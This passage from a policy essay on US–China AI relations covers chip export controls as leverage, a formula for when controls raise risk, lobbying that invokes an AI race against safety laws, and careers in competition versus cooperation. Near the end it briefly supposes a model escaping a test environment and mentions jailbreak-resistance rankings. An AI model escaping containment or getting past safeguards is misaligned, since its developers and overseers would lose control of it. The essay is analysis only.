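The talks may have affected the controls. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Seems 'Hesitant' to Control Chip Equipment to Avoid Hurting China Talks* (2025), a technology researcher said that the administration appeared to be avoiding new equipment controls for fear of losing a trade deal. It did tighten some equipment rules a month later, but those applied to Korean, Taiwanese and American companies' factories in China. Alternatively, a president who wanted a trade deal could have both eased chip sales and agreed to talk about AI to help get one.

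China also got little from the concession. Beijing held up a large shipment of H200s and discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips, so it is unlikely to have changed its AI diplomacy to get them. In mid-November Washington restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the Shenzhen summit took place within days. Meanwhile, AI models became much more capable, which gave both governments a reason to talk that was unrelated to chip policy.

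A record of what each side offered would be better evidence than the order of events. In the publicly known trades, Washington exchanged American technology for rare earths and a share of Nvidia's revenue, but never for a commitment on AI safety. So the controls did give Washington leverage, as their supporters predicted, but Washington used it for other things, and the analysts who designed the controls could not decide how a later president would use them.

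Using leverage this way can also weaken cooperation from allies. Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China* (2025) reports a panelist's warning that allies, including some in Europe, may back away from plans to depend less on China if they see Washington trading controls for commercial deals. The equipment controls rely on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies lose sales because of them. Those governments have less reason to accept the losses if the United States may trade the controls away in a deal with Beijing.

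The leverage may also shrink with time. Chatham House argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread and developers can improve their models through better algorithms. If so, a government that plans to trade chips for an agreement has a reason to do it soon. Still, Chinese technology companies have complained about the November rule, which suggests that they still value compute and that offering access to rented chips might win more concessions than allowing H200 imports.

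### The break-even condition

Let *q* be the chance of a deal if there are no controls. The risk of catastrophe is *r_c* if the two countries make a deal and *r_n* if they do not. Primes mark the values under controls, so *q′* is the chance of a deal with controls in place. Controls lower the total risk if

(1 − *q′*)(*r_n* − *r_n′*) > (*q* − *q′*)(*r_n* − *r_c*).

The left side is the gain from controls, which is the chance of no deal multiplied by how much safer controls make that outcome. The right side is the loss, which is the fall in the chance of a deal multiplied by how much safer a deal would have made the world.

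Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a deal is 20 per cent, and that the risk is 5 per cent with a deal and 20 per cent without one. The total risk is then 17 per cent. If controls reduce the risk without a deal to 17.2 per cent, as they would if developers spent a quarter of a six-month gain on safety, they raise the total risk only if the chance of a deal falls by more than about 18 points, to below about 2 per cent. If controls reduce the risk without a deal only to 19.0 per cent, a fall of more than about 6 points would raise the total risk.

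The result also depends on how likely a deal was to begin with.

| Chance of a deal without controls | Risk without a deal, under controls | Fall in the chance of a deal beyond which controls do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 18.4 points |
| 20% | 19.0% | 5.7 points |
| 50% | 17.2% | 11.5 points |
| 50% | 19.0% | 3.6 points |

Grunewald and Ziegler would fill in this table differently. Someone who thinks a deal is unlikely and expects developers to use their lead well need not worry much if controls make Beijing more hostile. But if they thought a deal had an even chance and expected developers to waste most of the lead, they should oppose controls that reduce the chance of a deal by even 4 percentage points. If developers use none of the lead to improve safety, any reduction in that chance does harm.

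If the leverage argument is right, *q′* is higher than *q*, and controls make a deal more likely as well as reducing the risk without one. Raising the chance of a deal from 20 to 30 per cent would reduce the total risk from 17 to 14.8 per cent, even if the risk without a deal fell only to 19.0 per cent.

The condition leaves out some effects. It treats a deal as equally safe however the two countries reach it, but a government that signs under pressure may look for ways to cheat. Controls could also raise the risk if there is no deal, by making China hurry. A "deal" here means an agreement that removes three-quarters of the danger, which would need limits that each side could verify. The incident channel falls far short of that, so the progress made in 2026 is weak evidence about *q*.

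A direct offer to trade concessions on export controls for cooperation on extreme risks would be better evidence of whether controls give leverage. At the 2024 Geneva talks, one side came to discuss export controls and the other came to discuss extreme risks, but neither is known to have proposed such a trade.

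## How threat assessments are reused against AI regulation

Analysts' warnings about China could also raise catastrophic risk by weakening safety rules in the United States, even if Beijing never reacts to them. An analyst publishes a careful warning about Chinese AI, and journalists, executives and politicians shorten it to a claim that the United States is in a race with China. Companies then cite the race as a reason to reject rules that the analyst may well support.

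### From an estimate to a slogan

Suppose an analyst finds that the best Chinese model is six months behind the best American one on a set of coding and science tests. The analyst also finds that its developer trained it on American chips rented abroad, and recommends closing that loophole. A news story mentions only the six-month gap. An advertisement then says that China is catching up, and a senator repeats the claim to oppose a bill that would make companies publish their safety plans.

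The senator's conclusion does not follow from the analyst's finding alone, because it also requires that the bill would use up a substantial part of the six months. Scott Alexander estimated that the laws of 2025 would use up a few days, though his figure is disputed. Without a similar estimate for this bill, the size of the gap is not evidence for or against it.

People cite competition with China to argue both for and against AI regulation. Dario Amodei, who wanted a strict rule for chip sellers, said at a conference in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Senator Ted Cruz wanted to spare developers from rules and argued at the same event that beating China should come before regulating AI, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

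Some arguments against AI regulation that invoke China do not depend on any estimate of Chinese progress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between countries and that several senators then took up their argument. One chief executive warned the senators against copying China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. He objected that rules would make America more like China, an objection that would apply however far behind Chinese companies were.

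### Three lobbying campaigns

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation published in May 2026, documents several uses of race framing by technology companies.

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Legislators passed the bill overwhelmingly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

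It is hard to say how much the warning about China contributed to the veto. Fortune (2024) listed it among several objections, including vague language, legal liability and harm to start-ups. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, Andreessen Horowitz also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he also worried about burdening the state's AI companies, and mentioned the global AI race as background.

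In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about an AI race with China. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

OpenAI used the argument most widely. Its March 2025 comments to the White House on the planned AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, increase government use of AI and loosen copyright limits on training data. Most of these requests had little to do with safety, but OpenAI also argued that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

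Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND, which could be a reason to blame companies and go easy on analysts. However, the article names both institutions among those that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI. It traces the chip controls to people who had worked at CSET, but it does not trace any of the three campaigns to a particular CSET or RAND report, so the first step of the route, from a careful warning to a slogan, remains unproven in these cases.

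### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the argument behind these campaigns the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race and write the rules afterwards. He does not dispute that AI raises national-security problems, but argues that deregulation could solve them only if three assumptions were true.

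The first is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. On a public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Lobbyists cite a narrowing gap as a reason to hurry, but Abiri sees it as a reason not to give up lasting protection for a lead that may disappear within months.

The second assumption is that rules slow developers enough to matter. Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and encourage investment. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. Regulation may hurt AI developers more, since a few months' delay matters more to them than to a car maker.

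The third is that the safety a country gains by being first outweighs the vulnerability created by hasty deployment. Abiri thinks deregulation would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the short term, then spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually leave people with systems they cannot control.

His evidence that race framing weakens rules consists mostly of statements by companies and politicians, paired with government actions. When Trump took office in 2025, he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and called its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, governments' only binding commitment was to meet again. But politicians can mention China to justify decisions already made for other reasons, so these statements do not show what would have happened without the race.

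Abiri's Chinese example is more informative because readers can compare the draft with the final rules. In July 2023 Chinese regulators issued rules for generative AI that dropped the draft's requirement for companies to get a licence in advance, but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content controls. Abiri cites scholars who think competition with other countries encouraged this leniency, though he concedes that the government's internal debates are hidden and that the evidence is circumstantial.

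American talk of an AI race may also affect debates over AI regulation in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard a participant at a Shanghai conference say that the US plan's opening line about a race made it harder for Chinese advocates to argue for guardrails. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

### How a testing order shrank

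In 2026, Trump backed off an executive order on AI and, the same day, gave the race with China as his reason. The order, which he was due to sign on May 21, would have let companies voluntarily give the government access to powerful models before release. The draft stated explicitly that it did not set up a licensing system. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the draft allowed up to 90 days for tests and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support.

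About three hours before the ceremony, the White House called it off. Trump said he did not want to do anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called him that morning, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks feared a voluntary system could turn into a licensing regime, slow American companies and hand China the lead. But one of their sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

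Twelve days later, on June 2, the White House released a version of the order. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that it asked companies to allow the government up to 30 days for testing. The cut from 90 days to 30 is consistent with the view that race framing weakens rules without always stopping them, but practical problems with a long testing period may also explain it. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who thought the original order was worth its drawbacks, still doubted that the government's testing centre could handle all the models that might arrive within 90 days.

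In September, Trump again used the AI race as an argument against caution, even though the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slowdown. The day before, Amodei had said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed. When a reporter asked about this, Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said some guardrails were needed but warned against losing America's edge over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

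### Laws that passed anyway

Race framing has not stopped states from regulating AI, which suggests it is less powerful than its critics fear. California has enacted SB 53, and New York has enacted the RAISE Act. CERRE (2026), a Brussels think tank on regulation, notes that both states passed AI laws broadly in line with Biden's approach while the federal government was organising its policy around the race with China.

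SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and reports of critical incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These laws weaken the claim that race framing can block any rule, but they do less to weaken the claim that it makes rules milder. SB 1047 would have made companies liable for harms their models caused and required a way to shut a model down. SB 53 does neither. Supporters may have dropped those provisions because of warnings about China, because of Newsom's veto, or because of ordinary objections to legal liability. Each explanation fits the outcome, so only the record of the negotiations could distinguish them.

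In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China, but Congress did not enact the ban.

The framing does not seem to have turned the public against regulation either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found the strongest support for regulating AI in China, Britain and the United States. Kahn cites a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models for safety before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, commissioned the poll, so the figure warrants some caution.

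The argument may work better on a few officials. The investor Marc Andreessen says that policymakers in Washington who favour regulation change their position when he mentions China, according to Responsible Statecraft. He is judging his own persuasiveness, but the May telephone calls show that a few well-placed people can matter more than a poll.

### When "China" means one actor

Safety advocates' careless wording sometimes helps to frame AI development as a race. In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that China had "made several efforts to preserve their chip access". It listed smuggling, buying chips just under the legal performance limit and investing in the domestic chip industry.

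An AI safety researcher complained to the centre and published the letter on the EA Forum. The researcher asked who this "China" was, because the sentence attributed the actions of smugglers, private companies and the government to one actor with one plan. Nvidia, an American company, had helped by designing chips it could legally sell to Chinese customers. The researcher also objected to the statement that the United States and China were competing for chips, because Google probably cares more about Microsoft's supply than Alibaba's.

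The wording of a threat assessment affects which policy seems reasonable. Washington might threaten Beijing if the Chinese government runs the smuggling, but better customs checks and tracking would do more if criminals and careless distributors run it. A reader who imagines one determined opponent may also conclude that any American safety rule gives that opponent an advantage, and forget that Chinese developers have to undergo security assessments too.

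A commenter on the forum agreed that people talk too readily about countries as single actors, but thought the researcher went too far in denying that governments were meaningful players in AI. The American government cares whether Google or Alibaba gets more chips, which is why it has export controls and subsidies. American military and space programmes also created much of the early demand for semiconductors, and Taiwan's government provided half of TSMC's start-up money. The researcher replied that governments had influence, but mostly through blunt economic measures, and were not directing AI development as they had directed the space race.

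The commenter's point has since become stronger. It is accurate to say that Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 and that Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. But the researcher's complaint still applies to sentences that attribute a start-up's new model or a smuggler's shipment to "China".

### Would companies have done it without the analysts?

The best reply to the charge against safety-motivated analysts is that companies did not need their work to invoke competition with China, and were doing so before CSET opened in 2019. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial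 recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

Companies also use other arguments against regulation. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab found 249 cases that fitted patterns of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own interests. The companies' most common stories were about "red tape" and regulation stifling innovation, according to Irish Tech News' *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*. David Edelman, who has taken part in the unofficial talks with China, doubts that the race drives most American policy. He said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* that Americans put too much weight on it because it is simple.

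This makes it unlikely that the campaigns would have disappeared if every safety-motivated analyst had stayed out of Washington. The most plausible harm from these analysts is that they may have made the argument more persuasive by raising the apparent stakes. In 2018, Zuckerberg was warning about lost business. By the end of the Biden administration, officials were talking about a race in which the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently, an idea that Leopold Aschenbrenner and others worried about catastrophe had promoted. If a few months could decide who rules the world, even a short delay for safety testing seems hard to justify.

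China specialists can also cast doubt on the idea of an AI race, as CSET's early research did. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States would have a decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese leaders treat AI as a tool for their economic, political and social goals. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise compute for building it.

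Correcting inflated estimates of China's AI capabilities has limited value, though, because people argue against regulation whether the gap between the United States and China is narrow or wide. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said the close race showed that Trump was right to rescind Biden's order. In May 2026, Trump postponed the testing order because America was ahead. A better estimate of the gap would not have answered both arguments. It would have been more useful to estimate how much delay the order would cause and to describe the rules Chinese developers already face.

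### Evidence that would show the analysts' influence

Researchers could begin with lobbyists' advertisements, testimony and comments on the AI Action Plan, which are mostly public. They could check how often lobbyists cite CSET, RAND or similar sources, and whether they keep the original qualifications. If lobbyists rarely cite these sources, or relied on the same claims before the analysts published, the case against the analysts is weaker. A lack of citations would not rule out the analysts' influence, since officials also absorb ideas in private briefings.

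An experiment could test how the wording of a threat assessment affects support for regulation. Researchers could randomly divide 400 legislative staff into four equal groups and ask them all about the same testing bill. The first group would read nothing about China, the second a careful assessment, the third a slogan based on it, and the fourth the careful assessment with an estimate of the delay the bill would cause. If support were 70 per cent in the first two groups and 50 per cent in the third, the drop would come from shortening the assessment. If support were also 50 per cent in the second group, analysts could not blame lobbyists alone. In that case, 65 per cent support in the fourth group would suggest that analysts could recover most of the lost support by including the delay estimate.

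Such an experiment would measure opinions rather than votes. Records of decisions would be better evidence but harder to get. Notes or testimony about the calls to Trump in May could show whether anyone cited a specific assessment of Chinese AI, who wrote it, and whether it changed his mind.

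## Can the same people and institutions do both?

Some American researchers who work on export controls describe the controls as AI safety. Zilan Qian, an AI policy researcher from China, objected in a post titled "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". An American who works on the controls replied with a blog post, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, that summarises and disputes her argument. They disagree about the label and about whether Americans can restrict China's AI while working with Chinese colleagues on the dangers of AI.

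### The dispute over the label

According to the blogger, Qian argued that export controls are not AI safety, and that Americans who treat them as if they were make it harder to work on safety in China and elsewhere. She described American researchers who told Chinese nationals about their work on the controls, or assumed that Chinese nationals supported it. She asked why anyone would "so naturally think a person from China" would help with such research.

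Suppose an American asks an engineer at a Chinese laboratory how it tests whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and then asks how many chips it rents in Malaysia. Even if the American regards both as safety questions, the answer about chips could help Washington cut off the laboratory's supply, so the engineer has a reason to stop talking about the tests as well.

The blogger agreed that such behaviour was a mistake and traced it to bad reasoning. The argument was that AI safety aims to prevent a catastrophe everyone wants to avoid, the spread of powerful AI makes that catastrophe more likely, and export controls slow the spread, so everyone should support them. This leaves out who gets to keep the technology. People in Washington and Beijing can agree that only a few should control powerful AI and still disagree about who those few should be. Qian's phrase for this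 was "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on where they sit.

The blogger nonetheless considered the controls a form of AI safety, though a political one that creates winners and losers. But their effect on risk is the point in dispute. The blogger also wanted "AI safety" to cover human rights abuses by governments that use AI, which would make the term even harder for a colleague in Beijing to accept. "Export-control research intended to reduce catastrophic risk" is clumsier, but it states the work's purpose without requiring a Chinese colleague to agree that the work succeeds.

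### Leaving the two kinds of work to different institutions

The blogger thought that the United States could restrict China and engage with it at the same time because "the two faces are usually different". The US government and RAND work on export controls, while groups such as Concordia AI and METR lead engagement. A Chinese company that distrusts RAND can still talk to METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The blogger ranked controls with slightly hindered engagement as the best option, followed by controls alone, then engagement without controls.

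Some evidence suggests that this can work. Concordia published its risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory almost three years after the chip ban. The blogger also pointed out that Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe, so safety in China does not depend entirely on goodwill towards Americans.

The ranking rests on a comparison with nuclear weapons. The blogger thought it best to stop other countries from getting the bomb while also helping them with reactor safety and waste, and thought that stopping the bomb alone was better than helping alone. But under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that gave up the bomb kept access to peaceful nuclear technology in return, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Washington has offered China nothing similar for accepting the chip controls. China also already makes some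 of the world's best AI models, so its position is more like the Soviet Union's than that of a country without the bomb.

Dividing the work also doesn't help when only a government can make the promise. METR can advise a Chinese laboratory on a safety framework, but it can't promise that the Commerce Department won't restrict the laboratory's access to chips. The government that imposes the chip controls would also have to make any agreement to limit AI.

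An institution that does both needs separate staff for exchanges between experts, and participants need to know who funds the work and what else it will be used for. Otherwise, if a researcher from Shanghai describes her laboratory's testing at a workshop, and three months later an American think tank with the same funder as the workshop names the laboratory in a report recommending sanctions, she may reasonably wonder whether someone passed on her remarks. A published rule on the use of workshop notes would help, as would telling her about the shared funder before she agreed to come.

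Outsiders already see connections between work on competition with China and work on AI risk. Paul Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review that AI alignment circles first popularised the idea of compute as a strategic chokepoint, and he traced some of the thinking to early papers by Nick Bostrom at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, has also funded several organisations doing work in China, according to 80,000 Hours. A shared funder does not prove shared plans, and those organisations may have nothing to do with chips, but a Chinese official could still advise a laboratory to decline an invitation because of the connection.

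Even complete separation might not protect an institution. In March 2021 China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country, in response to European sanctions on Chinese officials. 80,000 Hours notes that China's sanctions barred their targets from travelling to China or doing business there.

Separating the two kinds of work also has a drawback. The blogger advised people who design chip controls to live in China for as long as they can and to listen to Chinese people inside and outside the AI industry. That is good advice for anyone who wants to predict how Beijing will react, but following it would mix the people who restrict China with the people who engage with it. They could do both honestly by saying at the start what they work on, though this would end some conversations early.

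### What doing both has cost

Dario Amodei argued for both cooperation and competition with China in an essay on September 12, 2026. He called for AI companies to slow down and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as Castillo and Chan reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

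Two days later, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry answered a question about the essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times had already dismissed the essay. Because Amodei had made both requests in one essay, Chinese officials could treat the proposed slowdown as another way to hold China back, without having to discuss whether it was a good idea.

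They might have rejected it anyway. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. If he was right about China's position, Amodei lost little by also asking for chip controls. The quarrel also didn't stop the two governments from agreeing on an incident channel less than two weeks later.

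Some Chinese readers have also separated Amodei's warnings from his views on chips. In January, he published an essay on the risks of AI. AI Era, an influential WeChat account, summarised it faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant", according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). AI Era isn't a government body, but its readers may include the engineers whom safety researchers most want to reach.

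Governments do both more easily. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed the incident alerts to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20 while keeping chip controls out of the talks. Beijing accepted within the week. In October, as the two countries made progress on the alerts, Beijing announced its own draft controls on AI exports (PBS News, *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI*, 2026). Each government expects the other to pursue its own interests, so neither loses a reputation for neutrality by imposing controls. The relationship may still have limits. After the Shenzhen summit, analysts told CNA that the new American chip curbs would test a fragile détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

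Individuals can also move from one kind of work to the other. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, is one of the former officials who value AI talks for what they reveal about China. Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Her old job gives her credibility in Washington, but a Chinese official who reads such remarks may doubt that she supports the talks for the sake of safety.

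An early job or study abroad can limit a young person's later career options. 80,000 Hours warns that working for Huawei, SenseTime or Z.ai, Chinese companies under American trade restrictions, could make it harder to get a US security clearance. In China, more than six months of study abroad may disqualify a person from some public-sector posts, including some in the police. It is less clear how time in China affects an American career. The Boren Awards, which fund language study for people who want to work for the US government, include China among their preferred destinations. 80,000 Hours also expects people who worked in China for foreign media to face fewer problems than those who worked for organisations tied to the Chinese government.

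Nationality also affects which jobs people can get. According to 80,000 Hours, a mix of nationalities often helps in work on coordination, but a Chinese citizen who wants to be a China analyst at an American think tank may face extra scrutiny. Some people therefore work on cooperation because employers focused on competition with China are less likely to hire them, whatever their views on export controls.

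### Work that serves both aims

Accurate estimates of what China can do and wants to do are useful to almost everyone, whether they favor competition or cooperation. In April 2026 Andrew Lohn, a specialist in AI and security, testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), he warned against assuming that China shares the American fixation on the most advanced models, and said that Chinese companies had taken the lead in open models, which even major American companies use because they can run them on their own servers. Someone who wants to compete would conclude from this that the United States needs better open models, while someone preparing talks would conclude that Beijing may have less to lose from limits on the most powerful systems than Washington assumes.

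Lee's study of China's safety debate comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project, which is devoted to American competitiveness, but it may be just as useful to negotiators. She argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while Chinese officials mainly weigh speed against the Communist Party's control over information and society. Her best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. He listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security, where one example was a faked video of a senior leader that might set off unrest. Lee thinks the people in China who worry about losing control of advanced AI have much less authority than the security and industry ministries. An American delegation that meets only the people with this worry could come home too optimistic.

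Safety measurements can also mislead when people summarize them. Concordia runs a public website in Chinese and English that scores 47 advanced models on ability and on safety in five areas, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Its ranking agrees with tests by FAR.AI, a research group that studies how easily users can get past a model's safeguards, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to break, Google's and xAI's are easier, and Chinese models are easier still. But without OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, most of the difference between American and Chinese models disappears. "Chinese AI is less safe" would therefore describe the averages fairly but would not be a good guide to which companies need to improve.

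Protecting models from theft also serves both aims. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Theft by China could quickly erase an American lead. A criminal group that stole a dangerous model could remove its safeguards and would not be bound by the original developer's decision to pause. Each country can secure its own laboratories without waiting for an agreement.

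Theft is an awkward subject for talks, though, because many Americans think China is the thief. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, 2026) responded to a congressional report that accused China of stealing advanced AI. Xiao, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, wrote that such beliefs shape American policy whether or not they are fully substantiated. The two governments would probably find it easier to discuss theft by terrorists or criminals. Better security also does nothing about distillation, which uses a model's outputs, or about the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

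Chip monitoring could become especially important if the United States and China ever agree to limit AI. The location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act are meant to enforce export controls, as Chatham House explains, but inspectors verifying such an agreement would also want to know where the chips are.

Verifying an agreement with China would require much more than confirming where chips are. Suppose China declares a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and a location check confirms that all of them are there. The check does not show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. It also misses 30,000 Huawei chips in the next building. An agreement would need a system that covers American data centres too and that both sides trust, whereas the Act would create one accountable to Washington. Engineers who work on that system will learn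 things needed for a treaty, but Chinese officials might distrust the same equipment because Washington first used it to enforce a ban.

The blogger suggested a compromise in which the United States would stop all chip sales to China but give Chinese companies broad access to rented compute, monitored for dangerous uses. The companies could keep developing AI, and Washington could still cut them off. The blogger admitted that China would find this condescending, but thought current models were well below a dangerous level. That view became harder to defend after April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with what Chow calls unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. The November rule on rented compute would still allow this arrangement, since the Commerce Department could make monitoring a condition of a licence, but Chinese companies would then have to let Americans see some of how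 they train their models.

Procedures for reporting incidents require less of each side. Bessent presents them as compatible with rivalry. He said in November that the two countries must "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first crisis. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, also works on AI in nuclear command systems and on a communications network meant to keep working during a conflict.

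If an American company reports exactly how its model escaped from a test environment, Chinese developers can check their own systems for the same flaw, but Chinese intelligence also learns where the company is weak. Software companies face a similar problem, and they often announce a security flaw but withhold the details until they have fixed it. A specialist could write the same delay into the procedure for AI warnings.

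### How many people already do this work

In 2021, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people were working to improve coordination between China and the West on AI. It guessed that fewer than 1,000 people in the world worked full-time on AI governance, and that fewer than 10 per cent of them were working on such coordination. The estimate predates the chip ban, ChatGPT and the official talks, so today's number could well be higher. There seems to be no newer count, and no count at all of people doing competitive work. CSET's staff numbers are a poor guide, because many of its researchers studied other subjects.

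If the field is still that small, one more person could make a real difference. But it may be small because few jobs come with any access to decisions, in which case more applicants would not help much. 80,000 Hours expects the typical person on this path to have little impact, because four conditions would have to hold: the person is in the right place at the right time, they have good judgement, AI turns out to matter as much as feared, and coordination is possible but not certain to happen anyway. If each condition had an even chance and they were independent, all four would hold about 6 per cent of the time. 80,000 Hours still recommends the path to some people, because the impact could be very large if all four held.

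### Choosing between two jobs

Someone choosing between a competitive job and a cooperative one can start by asking which decisions each role might change. "Working on export controls" is too vague a description to answer this, but "estimating how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, for the officials who decide on licences" is specific enough. They can then ask who would otherwise take the job, since their own effect is only the difference between their work and that person's.

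It also helps to read the employer's last few reports and find out who cited them and why, since a company may cite a report on chips in its campaign against a testing law. Finally, work on export controls is useful mainly if the leading country uses its lead carefully, while work on agreements is useful mainly if both governments come to want one.

Suppose a think tank is hiring an analyst to study rented compute, and a group that runs unofficial talks is hiring someone to draft reporting rules for the incident channel. The invented scores below show how much filling each job would lower catastrophic risk compared with leaving it empty. A negative score means that filling the job would raise the risk.

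| | The two countries agree on limits | No agreement, but the leader uses its lead for safety | No agreement, and the leader does not slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip analyst | −2 | +6 | −1 |
| Incident specialist | +6 | +1 | +1 |

Maya gives these futures chances of 10, 60 and 30 per cent. The chip job is then worth 0.1 × (−2) + 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × (−1) = 3.1 points, and the incident job 1.5. Daniel gives them 40, 10 and 50 per cent, which makes the chip job worth −0.7 and the incident job 3.0. So Maya would fund the chip job and Daniel the incident job, even though they agree about every score in the table. They might disagree about the scores too. Someone who thinks AI under Beijing's control would be as bad as AI that nobody controls would rate the chip job higher. Much also depends on whether export controls make a deal less likely, as the break-even condition for the controls shows.

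The best choice can change depending on who else applies. Suppose the think tank has another candidate whose work Maya would value at 2.6 points, while the only other candidate for the incident job does not read Chinese and would do work she values at 0.5. Maya would then add 0.5 points as the chip analyst and 1.0 as the incident specialist, so she should take the incident job even though she thinks the chip job matters more.

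If the think tank would otherwise hire someone who exaggerates every threat, and whose work Daniel would score at −4, he would add 3.3 points by taking the job, even though he considers it harmful. That is more than he could add as the incident specialist, even if nobody else wanted that post.

He should be wary of this reasoning, because almost anyone can use it to justify almost any job. It depends on him keeping his judgement under the pressures that analysts in Washington face. It also leaves out the possibility that his careful work would make the think tank more credible, and so make its other reports more persuasive. Before accepting, he could ask whether the think tank has ever published a finding that weakened the case for export controls. He could also tell a friend outside Washington what would make him resign.
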